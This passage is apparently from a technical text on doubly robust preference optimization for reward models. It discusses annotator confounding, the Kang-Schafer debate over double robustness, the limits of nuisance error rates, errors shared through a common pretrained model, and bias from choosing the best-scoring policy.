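DRPO doesn't correct for a change in who judges the responses, because its importance ratios account only for which responses people saw. Suppose experts write 90 percent of the prompts about a rare drug interaction. They choose the technical answer 80 percent of the time, and other users choose it 30 percent of the time, so it wins 75 percent of the recorded comparisons. The developer then releases the model to the general public, where experts write only 10 percent of these prompts. The technical answer would now win 35 percent of comparisons, but DRPO still corrects the preference model towards 75 percent.

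Hidden confounding does the same in the hospital. Suppose doctors choose stronger patients for treatment but don't record strength. Treated patients with a given record average 7, although all patients with that record would average 6 if treated. The outcome model learns 7, so its prediction errors on treated patients average zero.

The confounding does not bias the average win rate if the audience stays the same. If experts keep writing 90 percent of the prompts, 75 percent is the correct win rate for that audience, although it hides the disagreement between the two groups.

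Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a strong form of confounding on the HH dialogues. In the original data, annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an augmented version, which adds synthetic labels for the missing objective, to vary how often the prompt type matched the objective. When prompt type and objective always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored just under 55 percent on mismatched pairs, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy rose as they added mismatched pairs to the training data.

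A model with a separate output for each objective did better than one that took the objective as an extra input. Penalizing internal features that reveal the objective helped further, especially under strong confounding. But all three models were given each annotator's objective, which a developer usually doesn't know.

A second experiment shows that correlated features cause similar errors without any confounding. The true reward was a weighted sum of a response's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. When the scores were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly ranked 69.3 percent of new pairs resembling that data and 64.5 percent of pairs in which the scores were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, these figures fell to 67.6 and 57.8 percent. Ordinary held-out accuracy barely changed, so it would have revealed little of the 6.7-point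 drop on negatively correlated pairs. The correlation between the two scores in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

To detect confounding, a developer can give the same prompts to randomly chosen annotators and compare their choices with those of the users who wrote them. Random assignment also removes the confounding, though people may poorly judge answers to questions they would never ask. If the developer knows who the experts are, they can reweight the labels instead. In the drug example, multiplying each expert's label by 1/9 and every other label by 9 gives the correct 35 percent, but reduces the effective sample size to about 12 percent of the number of labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking users to explain their choices, which could reveal objectives that the developer hadn't thought to record.

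### Two wrong models

A doubly robust estimator needs at least one of its two nuisance models to be correct. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated what happens when both are moderately wrong. The target was a population average of 210, but only half of the people reported their outcomes, and those outcomes averaged 200. The analyst saw distorted versions of the four variables that determined both the outcome and who reported it.

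The wrong models looked trustworthy. In one sample, the wrong outcome model explained 81 percent of the variance, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct version. The next table summarizes 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each.

| Method | Wrong models | Root-mean-square error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Outcome model | 1.72 | 1.15 |
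| Doubly robust | None | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Doubly robust | Outcome model | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust | Reporting probabilities | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust | Both | 157.21 | 5.32 |

With samples of 200 people, the root-mean-square error in the last case was only 12.96. More data made the estimate worse because a larger sample is more likely to include someone whose estimated reporting probability is close to zero, which gives that person an enormous weight.

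Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the cause was highly variable weights, which they had warned about before. When they repeated the simulation, two of the 1,000 samples produced doubly robust estimates of −2,213 and −175. One person in those samples had a weight of 17,068 instead of 38.7. Removing the two samples reduced the variance from 6,854 to 890.

They also reversed the simulation, so that the analyst saw only the outcomes that Kang and Schafer had hidden. With both models wrong, the plug-in estimate now had a mean squared error of 26.6, compared with 11.5 for the standard doubly robust estimate and 6.4 for one form of simple weighting. The best method depends on details of the data that an analyst usually can't see. Kang and Schafer answered in their *Rejoinder* (2008) that they had never claimed that the plug-in method was superior. Both sides agree that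 extreme weights are dangerous, and neither simulation supports relying on double robustness when both models are wrong.

The same failure can occur in the three-response example, where the reward model overrates the rare response C. Suppose the developer doesn't know the sampling policy and estimates C's probability as 0.002 instead of 0.01. At β = 1, C's importance ratio rises from 23 to 115. DRPO's average estimate of the policy's win probability is then −0.35, which is impossible for a probability. The direct estimate is 0.64, and the true probability is 0.45.

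This error is detectable because the importance ratios should average 1 over the labelled responses, but here they average 1.9. As a more general check, Robins and colleagues propose fitting several models of each kind and computing the estimate for every combination. If one preference model is correct, its estimates should agree, apart from noise, whichever sampling model it is paired with.

Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, limit the error by keeping the corrected estimate between the plug-in and weighted estimates, with some slack on either side. Its error is then at most the larger of those two estimates' errors plus the slack. In the example, the method without slack would return the weighted estimate, 0.53, instead of −0.35.

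Their default slack is much wider, to avoid changing good estimates. With 1,000 observations, it is about 1.2 standard deviations of the outcome, or 0.6 for an evenly split win-or-loss label. With that slack, the method would return −0.09, which is still impossible. A developer could choose a smaller slack, but that might interfere with a correction that works. Recording the sampling probabilities when generating the responses avoids the problem.

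### Can a better correction help?

The doubly robust bias is a product of two errors. In *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) asked whether any method can do better when the nuisance models are black boxes, meaning that the analyst has the models' predictions and bounds on their errors but doesn't know what makes them accurate, such as smoothness or a small number of relevant features.

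For several standard targets, no method can improve on the usual first-order correction in the worst case without knowledge of the nuisance functions' structure. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) expresses this limit as the product of the nuisance errors. If each is 0.1, no method can guarantee an error below 0.01, up to a constant factor.

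How much bias remains can depend on what the analyst knows about the treatment. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies the model from the MTurk example, in which the outcome depends linearly on the treatment plus an unknown function of the other variables. The product is essentially the best possible if the treatment is binary or if the part of it that the other variables don't explain is normally distributed. If that part is independent of the other variables and not normal, a different correction can reduce the bias from order ε² to order ε³ or better, depending on the shape of its distribution.

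Two papers improve the general bound for the same model by splitting each nuisance error into two parts. *Misspecification error* remains even with unlimited data, because the model class doesn't contain the truth. *Estimation error* comes from limited data. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats the case in which the analyst can't learn the treatment model accurately. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (Gu, 2026) then covers the general case with one class of models for both nuisances.

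Write a₁ and a₂ for the two misspecification errors and s for the estimation error. Leaving out constants and the sampling error of order n^(−1/2), the usual bound is (a₁ + s)(a₂ + s), and Gu's is

a₁a₂ + s².

With misspecification errors a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.01, and an error from limited data of s = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.009 to 0.0035. With unlimited data, s is zero and both bounds equal 0.001, the product of the misspecification errors. Gu proved that no method can improve on the new rate in general. Better corrections can therefore reduce the effect of limited data, but not this product.

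Because s appears in the new bound only as a square, Gu and colleagues recommend nuisance models more flexible than the ones that predict best. This increases estimation error but reduces misspecification. The theory extends to other single-number targets, such as average treatment effects, but it doesn't show that the same choice would be best when the target is a whole policy.

### Do reward models reach the n^(−1/4) rate?

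The standard guarantees require each nuisance error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Some theorems give reward models an even faster rate. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis of KL-regularized training, for example, the root-mean-square error shrinks like n^(−1/2). But these results assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. If it can't, the error can level off above zero, as it does for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to cyclic preferences. These rates therefore don't establish that a language model fitted to real people's choices meets the n^(−1/4) requirement.

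A developer can look for evidence by training on more and more data and measuring the squared difference between predicted win probabilities and held-out labels. Suppose these are the results.

| Training pairs | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.2300 |
| 100,000 | 0.2150 |
| 400,000 | 0.2075 |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the distance to 0.20, which matches an n^(−1/4) rate because the squared error then shrinks like n^(−1/2). But 0.20 includes both the annotators' disagreement and any misspecification, and we can't separate the two using this curve.

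Labelling each held-out pair twice, with randomly chosen annotators, can separate misspecification from annotator disagreement. If the reward model's mean squared error on held-out labels is 0.20 and the two annotators disagree on 36 percent of pairs, disagreement accounts for half of that 36 percent, or 0.18, of the error. The remaining 0.02 is misspecification, so the predicted win probabilities would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.14 even with unlimited data. A richer preference model might reduce this error. The test measures the error on the sampling policy's responses, so the developer would have to repeat it on pairs from the trained policy.

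### Errors from the same pretrained model

Cross-fitting trains a model on different labels from those used to correct it, but two models' errors can still be related. A developer who doesn't know the sampling policy might fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model to predict preferences and another to estimate the sampling probabilities. Even if the copies train on separate halves of the data, both may do badly on legal language because the pretrained model did.

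The bias formula still holds when the two models share weaknesses, since it treats both models as given, but those weaknesses affect the size of the bias. Suppose the errors of the preference model and the probability ratio both average zero over the policy's responses, with standard deviations of 0.2. If the errors are unrelated, the bias is zero. If their correlation is 0.8, the bias has a magnitude of 0.032, close to the maximum of 0.04. The product bound already allows for this maximum, but a developer who assumes the errors are unrelated and will cancel will underestimate the bias. Overlapping errors are also why DRPO removed only about half of the error in the three-response example when both models were wrong about C.

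Pretraining can also undermine cross-fitting directly. If the pretraining text included a public preference dataset, the model may already have memorized some of the held-out labels, and splitting the dataset after pretraining doesn't fix this. If the model has memorized a random 30 percent of them, its prediction errors on those pairs are zero, so the correction removes only 70 percent of the error on new responses, even when the sampling policy is known.

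A developer can check for shared errors by rebuilding one of the two models from a different pretrained model and seeing whether the estimate moves by more than its standard error. A stable estimate is weaker evidence than a shift, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes, as the members of a reward ensemble do. Recorded sampling probabilities fix this problem by removing one of the two errors. To check for memorization, the developer can compare prediction errors on old pairs with those on newly collected ones. New labels fix memorization.

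### Choosing the best-scoring policy

An estimate can be unbiased for every fixed policy and still be too high for the policy that training selects. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 policies that all have a true win probability of 0.50. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.014, as in the earlier DRPO example with 1,000 pairs. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will be about 0.545 on average. With a million policies, it will be about 0.568. Similar policies have similar errors, which makes this overestimate smaller, but no correction to the individual estimates removes it.

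A *uniform bound* accounts for selection because its margin of error holds for every policy at once, including the one selected. For K policies with normal errors, a margin of about √(2 log K) standard errors is enough. This margin is 0.052 for 1,000 policies and 0.074 for a million. The selected policy's regret is then at most twice the margin. For infinite classes, such as treatment rules with numerical cut-offs, the VC dimension replaces log K, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

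The uniform bounds are useful when the policy class is simple. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) justifies simple classes by the limits institutions place on treatment rules, such as budgets, fairness and interpretability. A language model has no comparable limit. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log K is about 11 billion. If each pair contributes a variance of 0.20, a margin of 0.05 requires about 1.8 trillion labelled pairs.

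That count is far too pessimistic, because many settings give nearly the same policy and training reaches only a small fraction of them. The count doesn't show that a trained policy will have high regret. But a guarantee that ignores these facts is useless, and the developer can't work out from the count alone how many labels would be enough.

Cross-fitting the reward model doesn't solve this problem if the policy trains on the labels that correct the model. The developer can detect the inflated estimate by evaluating the finished policy on labelled pairs not used in training, because the guarantee for a fixed policy then applies. If the developer uses those pairs to choose among 20 saved versions of the policy, the selection error returns, and the highest estimate could be about 0.026 too high on average. Evaluating the chosen version on a final set of unused pairs gives an estimate without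 this bias. To reduce the selection error itself, the developer can compare fewer policies or subtract an uncertainty penalty before choosing.

Near-ties also lead developers to overestimate how good the best policy is. Suppose two responses both have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate averages 0.056. If one response is better by 0.3, the average overestimate is only about 0.001, because errors seldom reverse the order. In a tie, the overestimate shrinks only in proportion to the errors, so it never becomes negligible relative to them.

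Choosing either of two tied responses gives the same reward, so a near-tie distorts the estimated value more than it harms the choice. The distortion arises because the maximum has a kink at a tie, where the derivative that orthogonality needs doesn't exist. In D'Adamo's setting, where the data give only upper and lower bounds on treatment effects, the guarantees depend on how many people are close to such kinks. A developer can check for near-ties by resampling the labels, refitting the reward model and counting how often the top response changes.

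*Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* (Chen, Austern and Syrgkanis, 2023) replaces the hard maximum with a softmax, which gives nearly tied options similar weight. The softmax gets sharper as the data grow, at a rate that still gives valid confidence intervals for the value of the truly best policy. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect, because the best penalized policy is also a softmax. In the tied example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each response half the time, the estimated value of the best penalized policy is only about 0.0025 too high. As β falls, the softmax approaches the hard maximum and the overestimate grows back towards 0.056.
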